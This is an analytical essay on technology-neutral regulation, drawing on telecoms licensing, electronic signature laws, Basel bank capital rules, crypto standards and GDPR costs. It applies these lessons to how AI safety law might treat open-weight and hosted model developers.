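Number-independent services have lighter duties. For example, they are exempt from the general authorisation system under which other providers may have to notify the regulator. The Code moved the distinction between traditional telephony and internet services and gave a reason for it, so it is less accurate to say, as Meyers and colleagues do, that the Code removed the distinction. Services that use public telephone numbers benefit from a system in which any phone can reach any other, and public authorities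 keep that system working, so the EU thought it fair to ask more of those services.

This line is better than the old one because a company can tell which side it is on and lawmakers can debate whether the reason for it is good. It still isn't neutral between all services that do the same job. Someone who replaces phone calls with a messaging app moves to a less regulated service, and the Code explicitly allows this difference.

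It also came late, sixteen years after the first directive. Meyers and colleagues note that traditional telephony had declined so far by then that the argument had lost much of its importance. They add that the old gap may have had a benefit, since it gave newcomers more freedom to challenge the established telephone companies. A failure of neutrality can help competition for a while, although the companies bound by the rules complained constantly.

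### A hidden assumption about who does what

The service definition had the flaw that Reed found in data protection law. It named no technology, but it assumed that one company both carried the signal and dealt with the customer. AI law can have the same flaw. A rule addressed to "whoever provides the AI model" seems clear if one company trains the model, runs it and sells access to it, but not if a different company does each of these.

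The network definition avoided much of this trouble because a network usually has an operator, whatever it is made of. Replacing a network's copper with fibre doesn't change who operates it. But when calls moved onto the internet, a different kind of company could provide them.

The SkypeOut test offers one way to deal with such changes. It identifies the company that has taken on responsibility to the customer, even if that company owns none of the equipment. Applied to AI, it would identify the firm selling the agent, even if that firm neither trained nor runs the model. The firm could not avoid this responsibility by putting a disclaimer in its terms. It would have to get what it needed from its suppliers by contract, as Skype did with the telephone companies.

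This would work less well for safety than it did for telephone calls. If a Skype call failed, the harm fell on Skype's own customers, whereas AI can harm people who never bought anything from the seller. And when someone runs a downloaded model at home, there may be no seller to apply the test to.

### Opening the airwaves

Telecoms law also tried to make radio licences neutral. Mobile operators need licences to use particular radio frequencies, or spectrum. In the 1990s, European governments reserved some frequencies for GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile standard. Maxwell and Bourreau explain that policymakers thought a single standard was essential for creating a European handset market.

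In 2009 the EU reversed the presumption, so that spectrum licences had to be open to any technology except in limited cases. An operator with an old GSM licence could now ask the regulator to let it use the same frequencies for much faster 4G internet. The regulator would check whether the change might disrupt competition and could redistribute some of the spectrum if necessary.

This kind of permission makes existing licences more valuable, because their holders can use the same frequencies to sell a better service. Newcomers gain nothing directly, and neither do rivals whose frequencies are less suitable or already full.

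Britain faced this problem in 2012. Everything Everywhere (EE), a joint venture combining the British businesses of Orange and T-Mobile, was the country's largest mobile operator and held a lot of spectrum at 1800 MHz. In November 2011 it asked the regulator, Ofcom, to let it use that spectrum for 4G. Its rivals were still waiting for an auction of new 4G spectrum.

Vodafone's *Proposed variation of Everything Everywhere's 1800MHz spectrum licence*, the company's response to Ofcom's consultation, called the plan an "unjustifiable head start to the largest player". Vodafone said the plan could seriously undermine competition for many years, and urged Ofcom to hold the auction as soon as possible so that every operator could get the spectrum it needed.

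In its *Decision to vary Everything Everywhere's 1800 MHz spectrum licences* (2012), Ofcom approved the request in August and allowed 4G from 11 September. Connectivity Business News quoted its view that EE would probably "enjoy a competitive advantage" until other operators could launch. But Ofcom thought that consumers would gain significantly from having 4G sooner, and saw no material risk that a distortion of competition would outweigh this. In a passage quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom shuns concern and allows Orange UK and T-Mobile to launch 4G* (2012), it expected the advantage to be limited because the coming auction would let rivals launch during 2013 and EE was already obliged to give up some of its 1800 MHz spectrum.

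EE sold that spectrum to Three, the smallest of the four national operators. Enders Analysis' *4G in the UK* (2012) predicted that EE would be the only company offering 4G for about a year. EE launched its service at the end of October 2012, and Vodafone and O2 followed ten months later.

Ofcom and Vodafone could both have claimed to be defending neutrality. Ofcom was removing a restriction on technology, as the 2009 law required. Vodafone complained about the effect on firms, because the same freedom was worth far more to EE than to anyone else.

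Ofcom's decision seems reasonable mainly because the auction of new spectrum meant that rivals' wait had a foreseeable end. Without it, Vodafone's objection would have been much stronger. Making EE wait would have denied its customers a better service only to keep the companies level. In 2013 Ofcom consulted on requests from Vodafone and Three for the same freedom, then decided to permit 4G across all the older mobile licences (Ofcom, *Variation of 900 MHz, 1800 MHz and 2100 MHz Mobile Licences*, 2013).

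A licence that permits any technology is still more useful for some than for others. Maxwell and Bourreau point out that engineers have to divide the spectrum into channels, set the width of the gaps between them and limit interference. The engineers do this with one or more technologies in mind, and their choices largely determine which technologies an operator can use.

### Fibre as the benchmark

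A similar issue arises when governments want faster broadband. The 2018 Code defines a "very high capacity network" as one that either uses optical fibre to a point close to the user or performs about as well as such a fibre network at busy times. The Code's recitals present this as technology-neutral, since any technology can qualify if it is good enough. But fibre qualifies automatically, and its performance is the standard that every other technology has to meet.

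The United States moved away from a fibre preference in 2025. Congress had created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) in 2021 to pay for connections in places with poor internet service. The law gave priority to projects that met certain standards of speed and reliability and could be upgraded later. It did not explicitly require these projects to use fibre, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs the programme, interpreted the law as requiring it in its 2022 rules.

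In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency dropped this preference in the name of technology neutrality. Fixed wireless and satellite projects could qualify for priority if they met the standards, and states had to run a new round of bidding in which cost mattered much more. This helped satellite companies such as SpaceX, which already had satellites in orbit and could therefore offer to serve a remote farmhouse for far less than it would cost to lay a cable there.

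Supporters of the change could say that the old rules favoured fibre and made taxpayers pay extra for it. Supporters of fibre could answer that a cable lasts for decades and is easier to upgrade, so the cheapest bid today may not be the best value. The disagreement is partly about how far ahead to look. A rule can favour satellites without naming them by counting only the initial subsidy, or favour fibre by giving great weight to speeds in twenty years' time.

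The required speed also affects which technologies qualify. BEAD required downloads of at least 100 megabits per second, which satellite companies could offer to meet. A requirement of 1,000 would have sounded just as neutral but would have excluded most of them in 2025.

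## What did electronic signature laws show about neutral drafting?

As with broadband subsidies, legislators writing electronic signature laws in the 1990s had to decide which technologies the law would recognize. Many older laws required a signature on certain documents, and nobody could be sure that a court would accept anything but ink on paper. Companies that wanted to make contracts over the internet needed to know what would count as a signature.

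Utah chose a specific technology in its 1995 electronic signature law, while the US Congress declined to choose one in its 2000 law. The EU tried to combine the two approaches in 1999.

### Utah chooses a technology

Utah's governor signed the state's Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995, according to the law review comment *Misplaced Priorities*. The Act relied on public-key cryptography, in which each signer has two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a contract, the signer's software combines the text with the private key to produce a string of digits. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the string came from that private key and that nobody has since altered the text, even by moving a comma.

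The mathematics cannot show who owns a key, since a fraudster could publish one under somebody else's name. Utah therefore relied on certification authorities, which check a person's identity and issue a certificate linking that person to a public key. The state licensed these authorities, as FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* explains. The whole arrangement is called public key infrastructure, or PKI.

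The Act was influential at first. In 1996, the Deseret News article *Utah law making digital waves around world* listed Oregon, Chile and Germany among the governments using it as a blueprint. A 2009 United Nations guide, *Promoting Confidence in Electronic Commerce*, notes that legislators in this field often aimed for the highest security available. But most transactions don't need that level of security. A company ordering office chairs by email doesn't need a certificate, just as it wouldn't need a notary if it ordered them by post.

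Utah soon began to back away from its 1995 Act. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made it optional for a state agency to act as a certification authority, which the agency had previously been required to do. In the same year the Legislature adopted a second, neutral law, under which a signature could be any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attached to a record and intended as a signature. The state repealed the 1995 Act effective 1 May 2006.

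Utah chose a sound technology but misjudged what people would use it for. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, an analysis of the repeal, says that PKI was widely regarded as one of the safest methods. PKI also came into wide use elsewhere without any law like Utah's. Web browsers, for example, use certificates to check that they have reached the right site.

### Congress refuses to choose

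In June 2000, Congress passed E-SIGN, now the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. It prevents courts from denying legal effect to a signature or contract "solely because it is in electronic form". States may set their own procedures, but these may not require a specific technology or give it "greater legal status". Utah's Act had done almost exactly what this rule prohibits. The rule exempts procurement, so a state can still require a particular technology when it is the customer.

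Under E-SIGN, someone can still deny having signed, and private companies don't have to accept electronic signatures. Congress left the choice of technology to the people making the contract, so a bank can insist on ink or a certificate.

The Act is stricter where consumers might lose out. If the law entitles a consumer to written information, a company can send it electronically only if the consumer agrees in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that they can open it. The Act requires this result without prescribing a file format.

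E-SIGN also has a clause on "electronic agents", written long before today's AI agents existed. It says a contract is not invalid merely because such an agent helped to make it, as long as the law can attribute the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. The United Nations guide quotes an example from the official comments on a related model law for the states, in which a computer orders goods when stock runs low. The clause is broad enough to cover an AI agent that books a flight, but it doesn't settle whether the owner must pay for a flight the owner never wanted. That was less of a worry with a computer that just followed its program.

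### The EU's two tiers

The European Union's *Directive 1999/93/EC on a Community framework for electronic signatures* (1999) has a basic tier that accepts almost anything and an upper tier with strict conditions. E-SIGN and the Directive could both claim to be neutral, but in different senses of the word, which is the kind of ambiguity Reed complains about.

In the basic tier, an electronic signature is any electronic data attached to other data as a method of authentication. The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) gives typing a name under an email and using a PIN as examples. A court may not refuse such a signature solely because it is electronic, or solely because it lacks the certificate or device that the upper tier requires. It may still refuse the signature for another reason, such as doubt about who typed the name.

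An upper-tier signature automatically satisfied a legal requirement for a signature, just as handwriting did on paper, although countries could still insist on paper for particular contracts. The signature had to meet the four conditions in the table below, and the signer had to create it with a device that protected against forgery. It also needed a "qualified certificate" from a provider that checked identities, kept records and had enough money to cover claims. The Commission later called this a "qualified electronic signature".

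The table compares how a public-key signature and a typical one-time password, the short code that a bank might use to confirm a payment, fare against the four conditions:

| Condition | Public-key signature | One-time password |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs uniquely to the signer | Only the signer's private key can produce it | The bank ties the code to one customer |
| Can identify the signer | The certificate names the signer | The bank knows who the customer is, but outsiders may not |
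| The signer can keep the means of signing under their sole control | The private key stays on the signer's own card | The bank can usually generate the code too |
| Reveals any later change to the document | The check fails if anyone alters the text | A simple code does not depend on the text |

None of the conditions names a technology, and each sounds sensible by itself, but together they come close to describing public-key cryptography. In its report, the European Commission called the Directive technology-neutral but acknowledged that "in practice" the conditions mainly refer to public-key infrastructure (PKI).

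The rest of the text relies on the same assumption. For example, a qualified certificate must contain "signature-verification data" that matches the "signature-creation data" under the signer's control. These are general terms for a public key and a private key. Singapore stated its preference more openly. Its law used almost the same four conditions, then added that digital signatures with a trustworthy certificate would qualify automatically.

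An ink signature would have failed the fourth condition, because it looks the same after someone changes a figure in a paper contract. The drafters required more of the electronic signature than of the handwritten one it was supposed to match. They may have had good reason, since altering a computer file is easy and leaves no visible marks, but the extra requirement also excluded cheaper methods.

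Technical standards narrowed the choice further. The Directive let the Commission publish a list of recognised standards, and national authorities had to presume that a product meeting them satisfied the rules for secure devices. *Final Report*, an early study of the standards needed, recommended starting with components based on public-key cryptography, certificates and hardware such as smart cards. The Commission published its list in 2003. It maintained that products could also comply by meeting other standards, but a company with an unlisted technology would have had to prove compliance without the benefit of that presumption.

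### Most people used something simpler

In its 2006 report, the European Commission found that people were using qualified signatures "much less than expected". Smart cards and card readers were expensive, and many certificates worked with only one application. It was also difficult to keep documents readable and verifiable for over 30 years, as some had to be.

The Commission thought the main reason was economic. A bank that had given its customers a secure device had little incentive to let them use it with other companies, and might be liable if something went wrong. Most online banking for individuals relied on one-time passwords, which belonged to the basic tier.

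The Directive's conditions therefore only partly explain the low use. Looser conditions might have let cheaper methods into the upper tier, but they would not have persuaded banks to share their devices. Low use also does not prove that the law failed, because many people may have needed only the basic tier. The Commission concluded that the Directive had largely met its objectives and did not clearly need revision.

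Services such as DocuSign later made simple signatures routine. A signer opens a link in an email and clicks a button, and the service records the email address and the time. This is weak proof of identity, but in most contracts nobody disputes who signed. DocuSign also seals the finished document with its own public-key signature, so that people can detect later changes. The Directive's drafters had pictured each signer holding a key on a card, but public-key cryptography succeeded with the key held by the company that runs the service.

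The law firm FPS (2011) listed problems with the Directive, including fragmented markets, unclear wording and a lack of rules for new services that had developed around signatures. The European Union adopted the eIDAS Regulation in 2014, and it replaced the Directive in July 2016. eIDAS kept the two tiers but applied directly in every member state and required each country to recognise qualified signatures from the others.

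eIDAS also relaxed the condition about control. The old wording suggested that signers had to hold their own keys. Under eIDAS, a trusted company can keep the key on its server as long as there is a high level of confidence that only the signer can use it. The signer can then approve a document from a phone, without a smart card or reader. The function that the law cared about was control over signing, and physical possession of the key turned out to be just one way of achieving it.

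A 2024 revision addressed the cost of qualified signatures. It required member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 that let people make these signatures free of charge, at least for non-professional purposes. The EU has therefore kept this demanding upper tier for more than 25 years, and now requires governments to make it easier to use.

### "As reliable as appropriate"

A law can require a method to be good enough for its purpose instead of listing conditions. UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, took this approach in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a text for countries to adapt into their own law. Under it, an electronic method counts as a signature if it identifies the person, shows that they approve of the content and is "as reliable as was appropriate" for the purpose, given all the circumstances.

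The United Nations guide lists thirteen sets of factors that a court might consider, including the value of the deal, how often the parties trade, what is customary in their industry and what the alternatives cost. A typed name might be enough for a bakery's weekly flour order but not for the sale of the bakery. The test also lets a court expect more as better methods become common.

Because of this flexibility, a company choosing a signature system has to guess whether a judge will consider it reliable enough if a dispute arises years later. A buyer who had undoubtedly signed could even use the test to escape a bad deal, by arguing that the method was not reliable enough for such a large purchase.

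In its Model Law on Electronic Signatures, UNCITRAL (2001) kept the reliability test but added technical criteria similar to the EU's. A signature that meets them counts as reliable, and a government can announce in advance which methods qualify. Countries that want an upper tier can use these provisions to build one. A 2005 United Nations convention dealt with the unwilling buyer. UNCITRAL explains that under the convention, a method that fails the reliability test can still be valid if the evidence shows that it identified the signer and indicated their approval.

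These texts have lasted well. In June 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) was combining provisions from the two model laws and the convention into a consolidated text. But many legislatures wanted more certainty than the 1996 test gave them. According to the United Nations guide, "very few" of the countries that adopted the 1996 law abandoned its neutral approach. But the guide names seven that did, nearly a third of the 23 countries it lists as having used the law by January 2007.

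### A benefit that only one kind of developer can get

Suppose an AI law presumes that a developer took reasonable care if it can identify its users, record what they do, detect misuse and cut off offenders. Each condition describes a function, as the EU's signature conditions did, but only a developer that hosts its model can meet them all. An open-weight developer could still release its model, but if sued, it would have to prove that it took reasonable care, while a competitor that hosts its model could rely on the presumption.

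How much this matters depends on how valuable the presumption is. Most businesses could ignore qualified signatures because a click was enough. An AI developer might find the presumption much harder to ignore if insurers charged far more without it or hospitals refused to buy from developers who lacked it. The presumption would then work like a requirement, even though the legislature had voted only for an optional benefit.

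Where the danger justifies this difference in treatment, the law should state the preference openly, as Singapore's did, so people can argue about it. Drafters can test for a hidden preference by trying to name two kinds of developer that could meet the conditions today. If they can think of only one, their list of functions probably describes that developer's product.

Another way to qualify would also help, like the convention's allowance for signatures that had served their purpose. An open-weight developer might show through independent tests that its model, even after modification, cannot cause the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent. This would suit a small model that diagnoses crop diseases but not one that can break into a hospital's network, and there is no obvious reason why the second should qualify.

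Signature law could safely be less strict than AI safety law. Companies signing a contract can decide how much security is worth paying for, because they bear most of the loss if it fails. The victims of an AI-assisted attack don't choose the safeguards, so a basic tier that accepts almost anything would leave them exposed. The "as reliable as appropriate" test also works better for contracts, because a court can usually remedy the loss later by ordering someone to pay. A ruling that a developer's safeguards were inadequate does much less for patients whose hospital has already lost its computers in an attack.

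## Does "same activity, same risk, same rules" work in finance?

Financial regulation is a closer comparison for AI safety than signature law, because a bank's failure can hurt people who never did business with it. Financial regulators have their own version of technology neutrality, usually worded as "same activity, same risk, same regulation", meaning that the law should treat two firms alike if they do the same thing and create the same danger, even if one is a bank and the other is an app.

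The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, applies this slogan to cryptoassets, digital tokens such as bitcoin that people hold and trade on a shared database called a blockchain. The FSB (2022) proposed applying it wherever a cryptoasset performs an "equivalent economic function" to something in traditional finance. The FSB (2023) then based its global framework on the slogan and added that regulation should be proportionate to risk.

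The slogan works well when the activity and the risk are both the same, but it gives much less guidance when two firms carry out the same activity and create different risks.

### Rules for activities and rules for firms

Banks often complain that technology companies compete with them under lighter rules. The competition is substantial, since big technology companies' lending had reached $572 billion by 2019. *Fintech regulation* (Restoy, 2021), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, examines the banks' preferred solution, which is to rely more on activity-based rules. These apply to everyone who offers a particular service, such as payments, whereas entity-based rules apply to a firm because of the kind of licence it holds and cover everything the firm does.

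The distinction matters when a combination of activities is riskier than each activity alone, and makes no difference to a firm with only one regulated activity. For example, a bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment, and lends the money for years to borrowers who may not repay. A firm that kept all its deposits in cash could always return them, and a firm that lent only its shareholders' money would have no depositors to panic. But at a bank, a rumour about bad loans can make depositors rush to withdraw money that the bank doesn't have on hand.

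Separate rules for deposits and for loans would not address this danger. Regulators therefore require the bank as a whole to hold enough capital, mainly shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The requirement also covers the bank's subsidiaries, even those competing with independent firms that have no such requirement.

Restoy argues that this inequality can be justified because financial stability and consumer protection matter more than a level playing field. Regulators could make the rules equal by requiring a banking licence from every payments app, but that would mostly protect banks from competition, since an app that takes no deposits doesn't create a bank's risks. The alternative is to split the banks' rules up by activity, but then no rule would cover the risks that come from combining those activities. Restoy thinks activity-based rules are enough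 to protect consumers and prevent money laundering, where it matters little who provides the service, but not to address the risk that a bank will collapse.

Restoy concludes that regulators may need more entity-based rules, including some for big technology companies. For example, one failure at a company that sells cloud computing to many banks could disrupt all of them. Extra rules for such companies would also reduce the banks' disadvantage.

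A fair comparison should also include the advantages that come with a licence. Banks can offer deposits alongside their other services, while payment firms usually have to keep customers' money separate from their own. China goes further and requires firms such as Alipay to hold reserves equal to their customers' total balances.

A regulator that ranks stability first could use that priority to excuse almost any unequal rule. Restoy's safeguard is to ask whether a rule that treats firms more equally would achieve the same goal.

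### The same loan under two rules

Bank capital rules show how a choice that is open to everyone can still favour large firms. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, which its members put into their own law. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups, so banks needed as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a solid one. Because the shaky company paid more interest, banks had a reason to choose riskier borrowers.

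Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this. A bank could keep using fixed "risk weights" or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate the weights using its own models. The models estimate how likely a borrower is to default (fail to repay) within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. The capital requirement is the loan amount times the risk weight times 8%.

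The table applies these rules to a €1 million loan to a company that has no credit rating and offers no collateral. It uses the Committee's standard assumptions about how long such a loan lasts and how much a bank loses if the borrower defaults.

| Bank's method | Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Not needed | 100% | €80,000 |
| Own model | 0.5% | 70% | €56,000 |
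| Own model, lower estimate | 0.25% | 49% | About €40,000 |

With an estimate of 0.5%, a bank using its own model needs €24,000 less capital than a bank using the fixed weight, for the same loan to the same company. If capital costs eight percentage points a year more than deposits, the bank with the model saves €1,920 a year and could charge the company about 0.2 percentage points less interest.

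Suppose building and maintaining the models costs €5 million a year. A bank would need about €2.6 billion of such loans to break even. A bank with €500 million of them would save less than €1 million, so it would be better off with the fixed weights. It would then have to compete against the larger bank's cheaper loans.

The actual costs were high enough to have this effect. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, report that many banks ended up with more than 100 models, and that a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before getting approval. Of the 1,603 German banks they studied, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half the loans. Regulators had set the requirements slightly lower, on average, for banks with their own models to compensate them for the cost.

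In a theoretical model of competing banks, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011, *Bank size and risk-taking under Basel II*) found that internal models improve on flat requirements if every bank uses them and they don't cost too much. But letting banks choose whether to use them gives larger banks an advantage, and the fiercer competition pushes smaller ones to take more risk. A rule meant to reduce risk can therefore increase it at some banks, including those that never adopted a model.

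The German evidence supports the claim about competition. Behn and colleagues found that banks adopting their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks.

### When banks assessed their own loans

Behn and colleagues also tested whether the banks' estimates were accurate. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks might lend to the same company while only one had moved its loan. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default, but only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

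For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected the capital requirement, which reduced the requirement by 12.5–17.5%. The estimates for these loans were also lower than the actual default rates. If the banks had used those rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. The estimates were lowest when banks had the most to gain, for example if they were short of capital. The problem was also worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more numbers themselves.

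Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and none of this proves it. The problem was greater among new loans, and banks did not simply cut their estimates for existing borrowers when they moved those borrowers' loans. In 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

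The models were too optimistic every year until the data ended in 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery, so the financial crisis alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. It is harder to say whether Basel II did more harm than good, because the study doesn't compare these failures with benefits such as extra lending.

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" to limit how much banks could gain from their models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, each multiplied by its risk weight) can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard method. If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the table, it would need at least €58,000 of capital for each, whether it estimated the chance of default at 0.5%, 0.25% or even lower.

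The floor reduces the large bank's advantage but doesn't remove it, because the small bank still needs €80,000. The floor also brings back part of the problem with the 1988 rules. A bank whose borrowers really have a 0.25% chance of default must hold capital as though they were riskier, so it has less reason to seek out safe borrowers. Regulators accepted a less precise rule because banks would find it harder to exploit.

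### Cryptoassets and open blockchains

The Basel Committee openly treated technologies differently in its December 2022 standard for banks' cryptoassets. The standard places digital versions of traditional assets, such as company bonds, in Group 1 if they meet a list of conditions. Stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can also qualify. All other cryptoassets fall into Group 2.

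The strictest part of Group 2 has a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 8% of 1,250% is 100%, a bank needs €1 million of capital to hold €1 million of these assets, as if they could become worthless. If a bank's Group 2 assets exceed 2% of its core capital, this treatment applies to all of them.

Such caution is easy to defend for a new token with nothing behind it, so bonds are a better test of neutrality. A company can record who owns its bonds in an ordinary database, on a permissioned blockchain (where an operator decides who can take part in running it) or on a permissionless one (where anyone can). If a bond has a 100% risk weight, a bank holding €1 million of it needs €80,000 of capital in the first two cases. On a permissionless blockchain, the bond falls into Group 2 and the bank can need the full €1 million, although the company is just as likely to repay.

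The Committee's reasons concern the blockchain. A passage quoted by Ledger Insights mentions legal problems, money laundering, privacy and doubts about when a payment becomes final. On an open blockchain, a bank may also have no operator to sign a contract with or to call when a transfer goes wrong. The Committee acknowledged in December 2023 that technical solutions might develop quickly, but it kept the exclusion when it revised the standard in July 2024. ICBA (2024), which represents small American banks, strongly supported keeping it.

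Much of the industry disagreed. In a joint letter, the futures industry association FIA (2025) and other trade bodies called the capital requirements "punitive" and said the market had grown so much that many of the standard's premises needed adjusting. WFE (2026), which represents stock exchanges, described digital versions of traditional assets as a natural development for capital markets.

The Committee has a good case that open blockchains create extra risks, but its reasons don't show that a bond issued on one needs 12.5 times as much capital. The standard already lets supervisors add a surcharge for weaknesses in the technology behind a Group 1 asset. A surcharge for open blockchains would still treat them differently, but regulators could adjust it as evidence came in.

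The standard was due to take effect by January 2026, but the Committee was already reconsidering parts of it. Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* reports that the Committee decided to speed up the review after trade groups called for a pause. In February, the Basel Committee (2026) promised an update later in the year. On 3 December it said the review was continuing and postponed the update to the first quarter of 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026). The Committee has not decided to change the standard.

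American regulators have taken the opposite approach to securities such as bonds. In March 2026, three agencies said that a security recorded on a blockchain should get the same capital treatment as the ordinary version if it gives its owner identical legal rights. OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), the bulletin announcing this, adds that the capital rule does not distinguish between permissioned and permissionless blockchains. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies clarify the capital treatment of tokenized securities* (2026) calls the rule "technology neutral".

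The American policy applies only to securities, so it doesn't treat bitcoin like a bond, and it doesn't show that open blockchains are safe. With identical legal rights, the company owes the bank the same money, but the bank could still have trouble proving ownership or completing a sale if the blockchain failed. The American agencies therefore apply "same risk" to the bond alone, while the Basel Committee also includes the system that records it. An AI regulator faces a similar choice about whether to judge a model only by what it can do or also by whether anyone can control its use.

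### Activity rules and firm rules for AI

An activity-based AI rule would cover everyone who uses AI for a particular purpose. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans might be required to have a doctor check the results, whether it downloaded the model or rented access to it. Such a rule is fairly neutral between forms of release and suits harms that arise from a single use.

Applying the same rules to the same activity would miss dangers that build up within one company. A developer might train a model, store its weights and sell access to thousands of hospitals and banks. A faulty update could then disrupt all of them at once, even if each had followed its own rules. Restoy's reasoning supports extra duties for that developer, such as testing updates on a few customers first and having a plan for failures. These duties would fall mainly on companies that host models, since a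 faulty update can't change copies people have already downloaded.

Firm-based rules need a firm to regulate, which is a problem for both open blockchains and open weights. The Basel Committee cannot regulate a blockchain itself, so it regulates the banks that hold assets on it. An AI regulator could similarly set conditions for hospitals and banks that use open-weight models. This approach works better for banking than for AI because banking rules aim to protect the banks and the financial system that depends on them. Rules for hospitals would make their own use of AI safer but would not stop a criminal group from using the same model to attack them.

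### Who can afford to test their own models?

AI law could repeat the Basel II problem if it let developers choose between standard restrictions and their own safety assessments. Suppose a developer must delay a powerful model's release by six months unless its own tests show that the model can't help with serious cyberattacks. Any developer could choose to run the tests, but a large company could spread the cost of a specialist testing team over many models and millions of customers, while a university group releasing one open-weight model could not. Fixed compliance costs have raised similar concerns in privacy law.

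The developer would also gain from a favourable result. Its staff could get one without lying if they chose easier tests or stopped testing once they had the answer they hoped for. The German banks' estimates became less reliable even though supervisors had approved the models and banks had to check them every year.

A minimum set of safeguards could work like the output floor, applying no matter how well a developer's model did in its own tests. But the safeguards would have to be ones that different kinds of developer can implement, or the minimum would itself be unfair. A public body could also test models free of charge, as the British government's AISI already does for some. This would help small developers and give regulators results that didn't depend on the companies' own judgement.

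### AI has no default rate

Regulators can check a bank's model because some loans default every year. If a bank estimates that each of 10,000 loans has a 0.5% chance of defaulting within a year, about 50 should default in that time. If 100 do, the estimate was probably too low. Behn and colleagues could measure the banks' errors because everybody agreed on what the banks were predicting and the central bank recorded the defaults.

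Nobody has a comparable record for dangerous AI. Tests can measure whether a model can break into a simulated network, but not how often people will use it to attack a real hospital. Even the test results don't match closely, since AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking differ. Banks can also learn from many small losses between crises, but the worst AI harms may come with little such warning.

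AI also has no equivalent of bank capital, which can absorb a loss whatever caused it. A supervisor who thinks a bank's loans are riskier than they look can ask the bank to hold more capital and still let it lend. An AI regulator could make an open-weight developer set aside money for victims, but they would receive it only after the harm, as with a court award.

The Basel Committee responded to open blockchains by assuming that a bank could lose everything. If an AI regulator made the same assumption about every open-weight model, it would have to ban them all, including the one that diagnoses cassava disease. To avoid a total ban, the regulator would need evidence about which models are dangerous, even if that evidence were much less precise than a default rate.

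## When does an equal rule favour the largest firms?

Basel II let every bank apply to use its own risk models, but the cost made this worthwhile mainly for large banks. Other rules can also apply identically to every firm and still strengthen the largest ones. Large firms may dislike such a rule and lose money from it, but they gain an advantage if their smaller rivals lose more.

This can happen in four ways:

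- **Fixed costs.** Much of the cost of complying may be the same for a small firm as for a large one.
- **Familiar products.** The drafters may have modelled the rule on what established firms already sell.
- **Access to regulators.** Large firms may have more influence over how officials interpret the rule.
- **Cautious customers and suppliers.** Businesses that fear breaking the rule may prefer to deal with whichever firm looks safest, which is often the largest.

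Much of the evidence comes from economists' studies of how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition between firms of different sizes. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to a bakery with a mailing list as well as to Google. Under its recital 15, the protection of people's data should be technologically neutral.

### The same bill for two developers

Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer €1 million a year in tests, documents and legal advice. This is plausible for a demanding law. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, cites a survey in which the average European organisation's privacy budget was €1.1 million five years after the GDPR took effect. The table assumes that each developer would otherwise earn a profit of 10% of revenue.

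| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €5 million | €5 billion |
| Compliance bill | €1 million | €1 million |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Profit before the bill | €500,000 | €500 million |
| Profit after the bill | Loss of €500,000 | €499 million |

A large developer would probably pay more than €1 million, since it has more models and customers. But it would have to pay €1 billion to spend the same share of its revenue as a smaller developer.

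The duties a law imposes determine how unequally it burdens large and small developers. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release costs about the same whether a thousand people or a billion will use it. The cost of monitoring requests grows with their number, although the developer builds the monitoring software only once. A law that mostly requires tests and paperwork is therefore harder on small developers than one that mostly requires monitoring. Even a modest bill can be too much for a university group that gives its model away, because downloads bring in no money.

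Penalties can have a fixed part too. The maximum GDPR fine is 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. That would be €200 million for the large developer in the table and €20 million for the small one, which is four times the small developer's revenue. Regulators have rarely fined small firms anywhere near the maximum. Johnson notes that most of the fines made public by September 2022 were for €10,000 or less, and that the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. But the maximum could still deter the owner of a small firm who reads the law before launching a product.

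### Familiar products, regulators and cautious customers

A rule modelled on existing products can help their makers even if it costs nothing to follow. When the EU opened old mobile licences to 4G, for example, the change most benefited operators that already held suitable spectrum.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the GDPR seems to suit companies that do everything themselves. First, a website that passes visitors' data to another company has to tell the visitors, and may share responsibility if that company breaks the law. A company that keeps the data in-house avoids much of this risk. Second, Google can ask a user once for consent that covers many of its services, while a small advertising company may have no direct contact with the user.

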